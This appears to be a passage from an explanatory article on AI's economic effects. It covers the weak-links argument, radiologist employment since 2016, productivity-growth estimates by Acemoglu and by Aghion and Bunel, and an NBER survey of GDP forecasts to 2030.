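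He also gives a more pessimistic reading of the steady trend. Electricity, engines and computers did not raise growth above 2%, but without them it might have slowed. AI might be the latest invention that keeps growth from falling.

Radiologists show how weak links can protect a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their work. Jones expects wages to fall where AI can do all of a job's tasks, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

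He warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. Producing much more requires progress at almost every essential task, but damage to just one can do great harm. An AI system far better than people at writing software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made the economy much richer.

Forecasts for the near future also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Either gain would be modest compared with those in the simulations where all machines improve like computers.

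*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, surveys academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a strong forecasting record and the general public. The median respondent in every group expects AI to become substantially more capable by 2030 and US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The survey's 2.5% is growth in total GDP, while Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% for 2075 is growth per person, so their figure implies faster total growth once population growth is added.

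Many respondents therefore seem to expect rapid progress in AI but only slightly faster growth, much as the weak-links argument would suggest. When the survey asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts forecast a substantial effect on the economy.
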